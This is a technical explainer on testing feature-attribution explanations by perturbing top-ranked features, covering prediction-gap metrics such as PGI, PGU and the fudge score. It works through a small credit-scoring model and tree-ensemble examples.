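# Testing Feature-Attribution Explanations by Perturbing the Top-Ranked Features

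## Feature attributions and the idea of testing them by perturbation

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, that measures how much each feature mattered to a particular prediction. People compute attributions for models too complicated to interpret directly. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to find the irrelevant detail that caused an error. The many attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers have devised tests to tell good attributions from bad ones. A common test changes the features with the highest scores and records how much the prediction changes, and a small change is evidence against the attribution.

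A lender in the United States that rejects a consumer credit application is legally required to send the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 but that the duty still applies.

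### A small credit model

Suppose a model $f$ scores loan applicants on three features: annual income in thousands of dollars ($x_1$), missed payments in the past year ($x_2$), and years at the present address ($x_3$).

$$f(x) = 0.5\,x_1 - 25\,x_2 + 4\min(x_3, 5)$$

Years at the address beyond the fifth add nothing. An applicant with an income of $60,000, one missed payment and eight years at her address is the input $x = (60, 1, 8)$, and her score is $30 - 25 + 20 = 25$. An attribution for this prediction is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3)$. The common methods give different attributions even for this formula, which is cruder than any a lender would use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods and give their formulas in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

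The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, measured at the applicant's values. In this example the gradient is $(0.5, -25, 0)$, so another thousand dollars of income would add half a point, another missed payment would subtract 25 points, and another year at the address would not change the output.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives $(30, -25, 0)$. For a linear model, this splits the output exactly into each feature's contribution. It is inaccurate where the model is nonlinear. Here the address gets 0, although it contributes 20 of the applicant's points.

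Integrated gradients repairs this with a baseline $x'$, a reference value that stands for a feature being absent. The method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the slope for the address is 4 over the first five of the eight years and 0 after that. The average slope is 2.5, and multiplying it by 8 gives a score of 20. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and motivated it with flat spots like this one, where a feature has changed the output but has a gradient of zero.

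LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. If its inputs are 0/1 marks showing whether a copy keeps a feature or replaces it with a reference value, a coefficient estimates what the feature's presence adds. If its inputs are the raw values, a coefficient is a slope averaged over the neighbourhood. For the address, that slope would fall between 0 and 4, depending on how many copies have a value below five years.

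SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The credit model is a sum, so order makes no difference and SHAP gives the same attributions as integrated gradients. Order matters when features interact. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the feature switched second gets credit for the whole output, so each feature's average is one half. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that "Shapley value" can refer to several computations, which treat the model and the data differently and can give very different results.

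### Sensitivity and contribution

The table adds one more baseline, an average applicant with an income of $50,000, 0.2 missed payments and four years at the address.

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | −25 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 30 | −25 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, zero baseline | 30 | −25 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, average baseline | 5 | −20 | 4 |

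The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a feature moves slightly from its present value. The scores in the other rows measure contribution, which is how much of the output is due to a feature having its present value instead of a reference value. LIME can measure either, for the reason above. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction between "local" and "global" attribution. The two kinds of score can disagree completely. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives the example $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at the point $(0,0)$, where only $x_1$ has a nonzero slope, but the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine.

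Contributions also depend on the baseline. The applicant's income ranks first when the baseline is zero, but her missed payment ranks first when the baseline is the average applicant, and neither ranking is wrong. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline when choosing the reasons to give in a denial notice, which is sensible if the notice is meant to explain why this person was denied.

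Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, examined how much of the disagreement between methods comes from these differences. They trained neural networks on artificial data in which they had set each feature's effect, then correlated the attributions with the true effects. Gradients did badly because, for a feature with a linear effect of one, the gradient was close to one for every individual, whatever that individual's value. Integrated gradients with the average as baseline tracked the true effects closely, as did the Shapley-based methods. But when only ten of twenty features affected the outcome, gradients picked out those ten almost perfectly if the effects were linear. So a method can be very good at finding the features that the model uses even if it is useless for dividing up a prediction among them. Koenen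 and Wright attributed most of the disagreement to baselines. Their data had no correlated features and no interactions, so the methods may well do worse on real tabular data.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, measures the two separately. To measure plausibility, it compares the words that each method scores highly with the words that human annotators marked as evidence. To measure faithfulness, it deletes the high-scoring words and records how much the model's confidence falls. On movie reviews, attention weights (the weights with which the network itself combines words) matched the annotators better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1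 is perfect. However, deleting LIME's high-scoring words lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention's words and 0.058 for random words.

A reader who judges an attribution by eye is mostly judging its plausibility. Ancona and colleagues point out that this favours methods whose output matches human expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely. It also confuses errors in the attribution method with errors in the model. If an attribution for a loan refusal ranks the applicant's postcode first, the method may have failed, or the model may really be using the postcode, and an auditor most needs to know about the second case.

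We cannot compare an attribution with the true reasons for the prediction, because nobody has a list of those reasons. Artificial data helps only partly, since the experimenter knows how the data was generated but not how the network uses it. Even knowing exactly how a model works may not be enough. The credit model's full formula, for example, does not settle which row of the table is correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a list of scores does not specify one. A reader could take the scores as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or just as a way of selecting a few features. On this view, whoever designs a test of faithfulness also decides which claim to test.

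### The logic of a perturbation test

Suppose an attribution ranks missed payments first for the applicant above. A sceptic can change only that number, rerun the model and compare the new output with 25. The output should change if the model relies on that feature and stay the same if it doesn't. This test is close to how some explanations are used. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan applicant who changes the features named in an explanation, which ought to change the decision.

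A tester ranks the features by the absolute value of their attributions, perturbs the $k$ highest (the top-k features) together, and compares the resulting change in the model's output with the change from perturbing $k$ random features or another method's top $k$. The comparison is needed because some models' outputs change a lot under any perturbation. The procedure requires no human judges and no access to the model's internals, which probably explains much of its popularity.

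The test relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook, including that the change is of the right kind and size. If the applicant's eight years at her address become seven, her score stays at 25, but if they become zero, she loses 20 points. The first change makes a contribution score of 20 for the address look wrong and the gradient's score of 0 look right, and the second change does the opposite.

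The model also has to behave normally at the changed input. An applicant with no income but an otherwise comfortable financial profile may resemble nobody in the training data, and the model's output for her may have little to do with its outputs for real applicants. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) cautions about a similar problem with images, where blurring part of a picture can add evidence for another class while removing evidence for the original one.

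Perturbation tests also assume that features can change separately. Some cannot, because they jointly encode a single fact or are correlated in the data. Even when they can, changing them one at a time may mislead. For example, a model might give the top score to anyone with a steady salary or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both can lower the score. Ancona and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while a method that blanks one pixel at a time did not. When the researchers removed pixels in order of score, the one-at-a-time ranking changed the output more at first, but after about twenty pixels the integrated gradients ranking had changed it more. They also proved that none of the five methods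 they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model behaves linearly. Which method performs best may therefore depend on $k$.

### From flipped pixels to added noise

The tests began with images. In 2015 Bach and colleagues ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by attribution and inverted them, black to white or white to black, a procedure that became known as pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They overwrote square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant region first, and continued for 100 regions, or about 16% of the picture. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ regions, their score is the average drop over $L$ steps, averaged again over all images:

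$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger area means a better ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a contribution method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did best on three image collections. Gradients came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random order. All five researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, though they stress that the test does not rely on the rule behind that method. In effect, the test 
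judged gradients, which are sensitivity scores, as if they measured contribution. The researchers explain that a gradient indicates which small, particular change would alter the prediction, whereas the test rewards finding regions where almost any change destroys it.

Petsiuk and colleagues based two curves on this idea in 2018. As Sarpong and Commey describe them, the deletion curve tracks the prediction as features are removed in order of attribution, and should fall quickly. The insertion curve starts from an input such as a blurred image and tracks the prediction as features are restored in the same order, and should rise quickly. The score is the area under each curve.

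For text, DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures that many later papers adopted. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability a model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words the explanation selects.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only those words are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. If a method scores every word rather than selecting some, the benchmark uses the top-k words as $r$, where $k$ is the average number of words that human annotators marked in that dataset. The benchmark also averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words to avoid depending on a single cut-off.

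An explanation can score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. If a film review contains two damning sentences and the explanation selects one of them, that sentence alone may keep the model confident, so sufficiency is excellent. But the model may also stay confident when that sentence is deleted, because the other one remains, so comprehensiveness is poor. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

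The catalogue of evaluation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists about 75 papers on tests of this kind. The tests differ in how many features they perturb, in what order, and how they score the result.

Deletion works poorly on tabular data. A word can be removed from a text, but a credit model needs a number in every column, and replacing a value with zero can be misleading. Setting missed payments to zero, for example, gives the applicant a perfect record. An alternative is to add small random noise to the chosen columns and average the absolute change in the output, which is called the prediction gap. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) perturbs the top-k features and should be large, much like comprehensiveness. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) perturbs all the others and should be small, much like sufficiency.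 Comprehensiveness turns negative when a deletion makes the model more confident, which would be odd if the deleted words were the reason for the prediction. The prediction gap doesn't show the direction of the change, because it uses absolute values.

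## How the Gaussian-noise test is computed

The calculation needs a model $f$, an input $x$ with $d$ features, and an attribution $\phi$ with one score per feature.

1. Rank the features by the absolute value of their scores, $|\phi_i|$, and choose the $k$ highest.
2. Write down a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for each chosen feature and a 0 for every other feature.
3. Draw one random number per feature from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise scale. Call the list $\epsilon$.
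4. Multiply the noise by the mask, entry by entry, so that only the chosen features keep their noise. Add the result to $x$, run the model on it, and record the absolute difference from the original output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $N$ times and average the differences. This average is the prediction gap for the top $k$ features:

$$\text{gap}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\big|$$

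6. Do the same for other values of $k$, and add up or average the gaps.

Step 1 uses absolute values because a large negative score also marks an important feature. Missed payments count 25 points against the loan applicant, and a ranking by signed score would put them last.

Step 4 takes the absolute value because Gaussian noise moves a feature up as often as down, so in a linear model the signed changes would average out to zero however much the feature matters. Comprehensiveness and AOPC can use signed drops because they delete or overwrite the evidence, which usually lowers the model's confidence.

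A single noise scale makes sense only if the features share a scale. If income is recorded in thousands of dollars, $\sigma = 0.1$ would mean $100 of income but a tenth of a missed payment. Testers therefore rescale the data first. Min-max scaling maps each feature's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1, while standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The choice affects the test because, under min-max scaling, one extremely rich applicant stretches the income range, so the same $\sigma$ adds many more dollars of noise to everyone's income.

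### The credit model under noise

Suppose the lender's data run from 0 to $200,000 for income, 0 to 10 for missed payments and 0 to 40 for years at the address. After min-max scaling, $\sigma = 0.1$ corresponds to $20,000, one missed payment and four years. Some of the noisy applicants will have 1.4 or −0.3 missed payments. The formula can still be computed with these values, although no real applicant could have them.

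SHAP ranks the applicant's address last with both baselines, but it ranks income first with the zero baseline and missed payments first with the average baseline.

A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ has an average absolute value of $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$. Noise on income produces a change in the credit score with a standard deviation of $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ points, so the gap is 8.0. For noise on missed payments, the standard deviation is 25 and the gap is 19.9. With noise on both, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10^2 + 25^2} = 26.9$ and the gap is 21.5. Adding noise to the address as well raises the gap only to 21.9, because the address affects the score only below a threshold. The applicant is three years above it, and the noise takes her below it in 23% of draws.

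| Ranking | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 8.0 | 21.5 | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Missed payments first | 19.9 | 21.5 | 21.9 | 21.1 |

The rankings differ only at $k=1$, where one gap is two and a half times the other. Averaging over all $k$ reduces the difference to 23%. Some of this reduction happens in every dataset, because at $k=d$ the test perturbs all the features and every ranking has the same gap. Two rankings also have the same gap at any smaller $k$ where their top $k$ features are the same set.

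### The fudge score in TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a classifier and its data. A nurse could ask, for example, how important body mass index is to a diabetes prediction. Attribution methods may give different answers, so TalkToModel chooses which one to show using the prediction gap, which Slack and colleagues call the fudge score. They wanted a single number because earlier tests either gave results at many separate thresholds, which made comparison hard, or required retraining the model.

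The fudge score is the formula in step 5, applied to the model's probability for one class. An attribution's faithfulness is then the sum of its fudge scores:

$$\text{Faith}(\phi, f, x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Fudge}\big(f, x, m_k(\phi)\big)$$

Here $m_k(\phi)$ is the mask for the top $k$ features. The system's designers chose $\sigma = 0.05$ to keep the noisy inputs close to the original. The system uses $N = 10{,}000$ draws and sets $K$ to half the number of features, rounded down. Categorical columns get random replacement values instead of noise.

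The paper writes the noise as $\mathcal{N}(0, I\sigma)$, which leaves it unclear whether 0.05 is the standard deviation or the variance, since the second entry would normally be a variance. If 0.05 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.22, more than four times as large, and the noisy inputs are much less local than the designers seem to have intended. Anyone reproducing the score should check which one the code uses.

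TalkToModel computes this sum for five candidate explanations. Four come from LIME with different kernel widths (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which set how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls off with distance from the input. The fifth comes from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to the model's outputs. The system shows the candidate with the highest sum unless the user has asked for a particular method. For a dataset with eight features, $K$ is 4, so explaining one prediction can take $5 \times 4 \times 10{,}000 = 200{,}000$ runs of the model on noisy inputs. This is practical for a small tabular model but would be slow for a large one.

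If the leading sums are less than 0.01 apart, the system picks the most stable explanation, the one that changes least when the input changes slightly. It measures stability by comparing the top-$k$ features before and after the change using Jaccard similarity, the number of features the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-three lists with two features in common score $2/4 = 0.5$. Slack and colleagues chose this measure over the distance between the raw scores because LIME and SHAP scores can have different ranges.

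Because faithfulness here is a sum, the 0.01 threshold is stricter for datasets with more features. With eight features, two explanations count as tied if their gaps differ by less than 0.0025 on average over the four values of $k$. With twenty features, the average difference must be below 0.001. Datasets with more features will therefore tend to have fewer ties, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations.

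### PGI and PGU in OpenXAI

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used a direct forerunner of PGU in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* to study whether explanations are less accurate for some groups of people than for others. For neural networks, which have no ready-made list of true feature weights to compare against, they added Gaussian noise to every feature outside the top $k$, at one fixed $k$, and averaged the absolute change in the predicted probability. Their definition takes the $k$ largest scores without mentioning absolute values. Read literally, it would count the applicant's missed payments among the unimportant features because their score is negative.

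Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, turned the idea into a pair of benchmark metrics. Shanklin and colleagues restate PGI with an explicit mask, and PGU needs only the opposite mask:

$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon \odot m_k)\big|\Big]$$

$$\text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon \odot (1 - m_k))\big|\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon$ is the average over all possible noise, which the benchmark estimates from 100 draws. The noise scale here is clearly a standard deviation, set to 0.1 on min-max scaled features. The benchmark flips discrete features at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. The reported score is the area under the curve of the gap against $k$, over all values of $k$. At $k = d$, PGU is zero for every ranking because no features are left to perturb.

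Implementations can report this area as a sum or an average over $k$. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the two differ only by a fixed positive factor, so the choice cannot change which attribution scores best on a given input. The choice can still affect comparisons between datasets, since a sum grows with the number of features.

OpenXAI's published tables do not quite fit the description of an area over all $k$. If they did, a random ranking should get nearly the same PGI and PGU, because the top features and the remaining features are both random sets, and both run through nearly every size as $k$ varies. But for a logistic regression model on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 continuous features, the random ranking has a PGI of 0.039 and a PGU of 0.098. The most likely explanation is that the tables stop at a fairly small $k$, where PGI perturbs few features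 and PGU perturbs most of them. If so, the dilution near $k = d$ affects the published scores less than the definition implies, but the scores also depend on a cut-off.

The benchmark seeds its random number generator with the index of the test input, so it uses the same noise on a given input for every attribution method. If two methods choose the same top $k$ features, they get exactly the same gap.

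### Other tests under the same name

Some papers use the name PGI for a test without noise. Islam, Jahin and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing the Transparency of Explainable AI*, cite OpenXAI for the metric but work with images such as brain scans and photographs of potato leaves. They set the top 10% of pixels to zero and take the absolute difference between the two predictions. Because this is a deletion test, it doesn't require choosing $\sigma$ or averaging over noise samples.

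The two versions can disagree about which attribution is better, so a PGI score is hard to interpret without knowing which perturbation produced it. Setting the credit applicant's income to zero changes her score by 30 points, and setting her missed payments to zero changes it by 25, so replacement by zero favours the ranking with income first. Gaussian noise at the scale used above favours the ranking with missed payments first, by 19.9 to 8.0.

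*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, puts such tests in a family called "guided perturbation fidelity". It sorts them by whether they perturb a fixed number of features or proceed step by step, and by whether they start with the most or the least relevant features. This classification covers both versions, since PGI, computed for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, starts with the most relevant features, and PGU starts with the least relevant if one reads its curve backwards from $k = d$.

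### Only the order counts

An attribution affects the score only by determining which features receive noise. The attributions $(30, -25, 20)$ and $(3000, 2.5, 0.1)$ for the credit applicant get identical scores, although the missed payment hurts her in the first and helps her in the second, and the sizes of the values differ greatly. The prediction gap therefore cannot detect a wrong sign or a badly exaggerated value unless the error also changes the ranking.

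At a single $k$, the order of features within the top $k$ doesn't matter, because the mask is the same. Order matters only when the test combines several values of $k$. The fudge score stops at half the features, so it is not affected by how an attribution orders the lower half.

Explanation infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does use signs and sizes. As Shanklin and colleagues set it out, the measure subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and treats the attribution as a prediction of the resulting drop in output:

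$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $\phi^\top I$ multiplies each feature's score by its perturbation and adds up the results. Doubling every score would leave PGI unchanged but would generally change infidelity a great deal. This makes infidelity a stricter test, perhaps unfairly so for methods whose scores are not meant as slopes. PGI can compare methods whose scores have different units, which is necessary in a benchmark that covers both gradients and SHAP.

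### Sampling error

An average over random draws differs a little from the true expected value. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. TalkToModel's 10,000 draws therefore give estimates ten times as precise as OpenXAI's 100 would for the same gap. For a feature with a linear effect, such as missed payments in the credit model, the standard error is about 7.6% of the gap with 100 draws and 0.76% with 10,000.

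The effect of a feature that matters only occasionally is harder to estimate. Adding noise to the applicant's years at her address usually leaves her score unchanged but sometimes lowers it by several points. The average change is 2.1 points, but with 100 draws its standard error is about 25% of that. Decision trees always behave this way, because their output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold.

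Sampling error matters less in a benchmark that averages over a thousand inputs, because the averaging removes most of it. TalkToModel has to choose an explanation for a single prediction, sometimes between candidates whose sums are close, so a large $N$ is more important there.

### Exact computation for tree ensembles

Sampling is hard to avoid when a tester can only run the model and look at its outputs. Knowing the model's structure can help. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, found an exact method for tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees and are a popular choice for tabular data. The method replaces the absolute difference with a squared one:

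$$\text{PG}^2(x, S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x') - f(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of perturbed features and $x'$ is the noisy input. Squared changes cannot cancel either, but they give large changes more weight. One change of 10 points counts as much as a hundred changes of 1 point, whereas with the absolute gap it counts as much as ten. The ranking that scores best on the squared gap can therefore differ from the one that scores best on PGI. Gajewski and colleagues accept this and think the emphasis on large changes is generally useful to people who want a concise explanation. They average the squared gap over $k = 1, \dots, d$ to get a score called PGI².

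A tree with three leaves is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the features are standardised, and the tree splits first on income, at 0, and then on missed payments, at 0.5. The noise scale is 0.3, and an applicant has an income of 0.3 and missed payments of −0.1.

| Leaf | Condition | Output | Probability with noise on both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | income below 0 | 20 | 0.1587 |
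| B | income at least 0, missed payments below 0.5 | 60 | 0.8222 |
| C | income at least 0, missed payments at least 0.5 | 30 | 0.0191 |

The applicant starts in leaf B, with an output of 60. Her income is one standard deviation of noise above its threshold, and a normal variable falls that far below its mean with probability 0.1587. Her missed payments are two standard deviations below their threshold, so they cross it with probability 0.02275. Reaching leaf C requires the income to stay above 0 and the missed payments to cross, which has probability $0.8413 \times 0.02275 = 0.0191$. The squared gap is the sum of each squared change times its probability:

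$$0.1587 \times 40^2 + 0.0191 \times 30^2 \approx 271$$

The expected squared gap is 254 with noise on income alone and 20 with noise on missed payments alone. Averaging over $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ gives a PGI² of 262 for a ranking with income first and 146 for the reverse. Squaring isn't necessary for a single tree, because the expected absolute gap is just as easy to compute: $0.1587 \times 40 + 0.0191 \times 30 \approx 6.9$.

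Adding a second tree shows why it becomes useful. This tree splits only on income, at −0.3, and outputs 0 below the split and 10 above it. The ensemble's output for the applicant is now $60 + 10 = 70$. If only income receives noise, the output stays at 70 when income stays at or above 0. The output falls to 30 when income lands between −0.3 and 0, which has probability 0.1359, and to 20 when income lands below −0.3, which has probability 0.02275. The expected squared gap is $0.1359 \times 40^2 + 0.02275 \times 50^2 \approx 274$.

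The probability of reaching both leaf A in one tree and the upper leaf in the other is 0.1359. This is the probability that the noisy income satisfies both leaves' conditions. Multiplying the leaves' separate probabilities would give 0.155, which is wrong because the same noisy income decides both splits.

Listing every combined outcome is easy for two trees and hopeless for forty. The square removes the need to do so, because it multiplies out into terms that involve at most two leaves each. Write $c$ for the original output $f(x)$, $y_u$ for the output of leaf $u$, $P(u)$ for the probability that the noise carries $x$ into $u$, and $P(u,v)$ for the probability that it carries $x$ into both $u$ and $v$. Then

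$$\text{PG}^2(x,S) = c^2 - 2c\sum_u y_u P(u) + \sum_u\sum_v y_u y_v P(u,v)$$

where the sums run over all leaves of all trees. If $u$ and $v$ are the same leaf, $P(u,v)$ is just $P(u)$, and if they are different leaves of the same tree, it is zero. An absolute value does not multiply out this way, so in general it would require the joint outcome of all the trees.

Each leaf confines every feature to an interval, and a pair of leaves confines it to the overlap of two intervals, from $l_q$ to $r_q$ for feature $q$. Since the noise on different features is independent, the probabilities multiply:

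$$P(u,v) = \prod_{q \in S}\big[F_q(r_q - x_q) - F_q(l_q - x_q)\big] \times \prod_{q \notin S}\mathbf{1}[l_q \le x_q < r_q]$$

$F_q(t)$ is the probability that the noise on feature $q$ is below $t$. An unperturbed feature contributes a factor of 1 if it lies in the overlap and 0 otherwise. If any two intervals fail to overlap, the whole product is zero. The same calculation works for any independent noise whose $F_q$ is quick to evaluate, even if the noise isn't Gaussian or differs between features.

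The running time is $O(n^2)$ for an ensemble with $n$ nodes in total. The algorithm walks down the trees in order. Each step from a node to its child changes the interval of only one feature, so the algorithm has to update only one factor in each pair's product. Calculating every product from scratch would multiply the running time by a factor that depends on the trees' depth. PGI² repeats the calculation for all $d$ values of $k$, which takes $O(n^2 d)$. Forty trees of depth four have at most 1,240 nodes, so an ordinary computer can easily handle the calculation.

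Gajewski and colleagues compared the exact method with sampling on three regression datasets: wine quality, Californian house prices and voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. They standardised the features, trained a single tree and an ensemble of up to 40 trees on each dataset, and tried noise scales of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each setting, they took 20,000 random pairs of an input and a feature set and asked how accurate sampling would be given the same running time as the exact method. They measured error as the total absolute difference from the exact values, divided by the total of the exact values.

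On single trees, ordinary Monte Carlo sampling had an error of about 0.13. The exact method is so fast on a single tree that only 100 draws could be made in the same time in most settings. On the larger ensembles, between 4,000 and 20,000 draws could be made, and the error fell to about 0.01. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random draws with a sequence of points that covers the space more evenly, reduced the error to about 0.05 on single trees and 0.002 on the larger ensembles. The exact method's advantage shrinks as the model grows because its running time rises with the square of the model's size, while the time per draw rises at most linearly. For a large ensemble, a few thousand evenly spread points are probably good enough unless two attributions are nearly tied.

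The single-tree results also give a rough idea of how precise OpenXAI's 100 draws are on one input. PGI's error should be somewhat below 0.13, because PGI averages the absolute gap, and squaring makes an average noisier. For a linear effect under Gaussian noise, the standard error with 100 draws is 7.6% for the absolute gap and 14% for the squared gap.

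## What the test measures, from the mathematics

The prediction gap has an exact formula when the model is linear, and the formula shows which ranking scores best. The same ranking also scores best for some nonlinear models.

### Linear and logistic models

Suppose $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight $w_i$ per feature, and the test adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features in a set $S$. The output changes by $\sum_{i \in S} w_i \epsilon_i$. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, here $\sigma^2 \sum_{i \in S} w_i^2$. As in the credit example, the average absolute change is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, so

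$$\text{gap}(S) = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\lVert w_S \rVert, \qquad \lVert w_S \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2}$$

The quantity $\lVert w_S \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector restricted to $S$. For any $k$, this length is greatest when $S$ contains the $k$ features with the largest $|w_i|$. Ranking by $|w|$ therefore gives the highest possible PGI at every $k$. It also gives the lowest possible PGU, because the remaining features have the smallest $|w_i|$.

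PGI and PGU are not independent evidence here, because their squares at a given $k$ always add up to the same total, $\frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2\lVert w \rVert^2$. A ranking that improves one must therefore improve the other. The scores Agarwal and colleagues published for logistic regression on the HELOC credit data come close to having this constant total. The squares of the random ranking's two scores, given earlier, add up to 0.011, and so do the squares of the gradient's PGI of 0.076 and PGU of 0.073.

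Logistic regression passes the weighted sum $z = w \cdot x + b$ through the S-shaped function $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to get a probability. Noise on $S$ turns $z$ into $z + \tau Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\tau = \sigma\lVert w_S \rVert$. The gap is

$$\text{gap}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(z + \tau Z) - s(z)\big|$$

Because $s$ always increases, moving its input further from $z$ in either direction moves the probability further from $s(z)$. A larger $\tau$ therefore increases the change for every nonzero $Z$, and so increases the average change. The best set is again the one with the greatest $\lVert w_S \rVert$, and ranking by $|w|$ is still optimal for every input, $k$ and $\sigma$. The same argument works for any increasing function of a weighted sum.

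### Smooth models and small noise

A smooth model is nearly linear close to any input, with the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ in place of the weights. For small $\sigma$,

$$\text{gap}(S) \approx \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\lVert \nabla f(x)_S \rVert$$

If the second derivative of $f$ in any direction is at most $M$ in absolute value, the error of this approximation is at most $\frac{1}{2}Mk\sigma^2$ for $k$ perturbed features. Halving $\sigma$ halves the main term but quarters the bound on the error. So with small enough noise, ranking by the absolute gradient gets the best score, unless the relevant slopes are zero or tied.

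The test tracks what the model depends on, in the sense that a ranking scores well if its top features are the ones that most strongly affect the output near this input. Whether a person finds those features plausible doesn't affect the score.

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proved a similar result for explanation infidelity, which compares the changes in a model's output that an attribution predicts with the real ones. If the perturbation moves one feature by a tiny amount, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If it sets random subsets of features to zero, with the subset sizes weighted as in the Shapley formula, multiplying the attribution with the lowest infidelity by the input gives the Shapley values. The method that scores best on this measure therefore depends on the choice of perturbation.

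### A ranking that is right about contribution and fails the test

The function $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 2.4 at the input $(0.5, 0.9)$. In a dataset where the features average 0.5 and 0.1, this is 0.8 higher than the output at the averages. SHAP with the averages as baseline assigns all of this 0.8 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is at its average.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
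| SHAP attribution | 0 | 0.8 | $x_2$ |
| Gap under noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.24 | 0.08 | $x_1$ |
| Change when the average replaces the feature | 0 | 0.8 | $x_2$ |

The noise test counts SHAP's ranking as wrong, and replacing features by their averages counts it as right.

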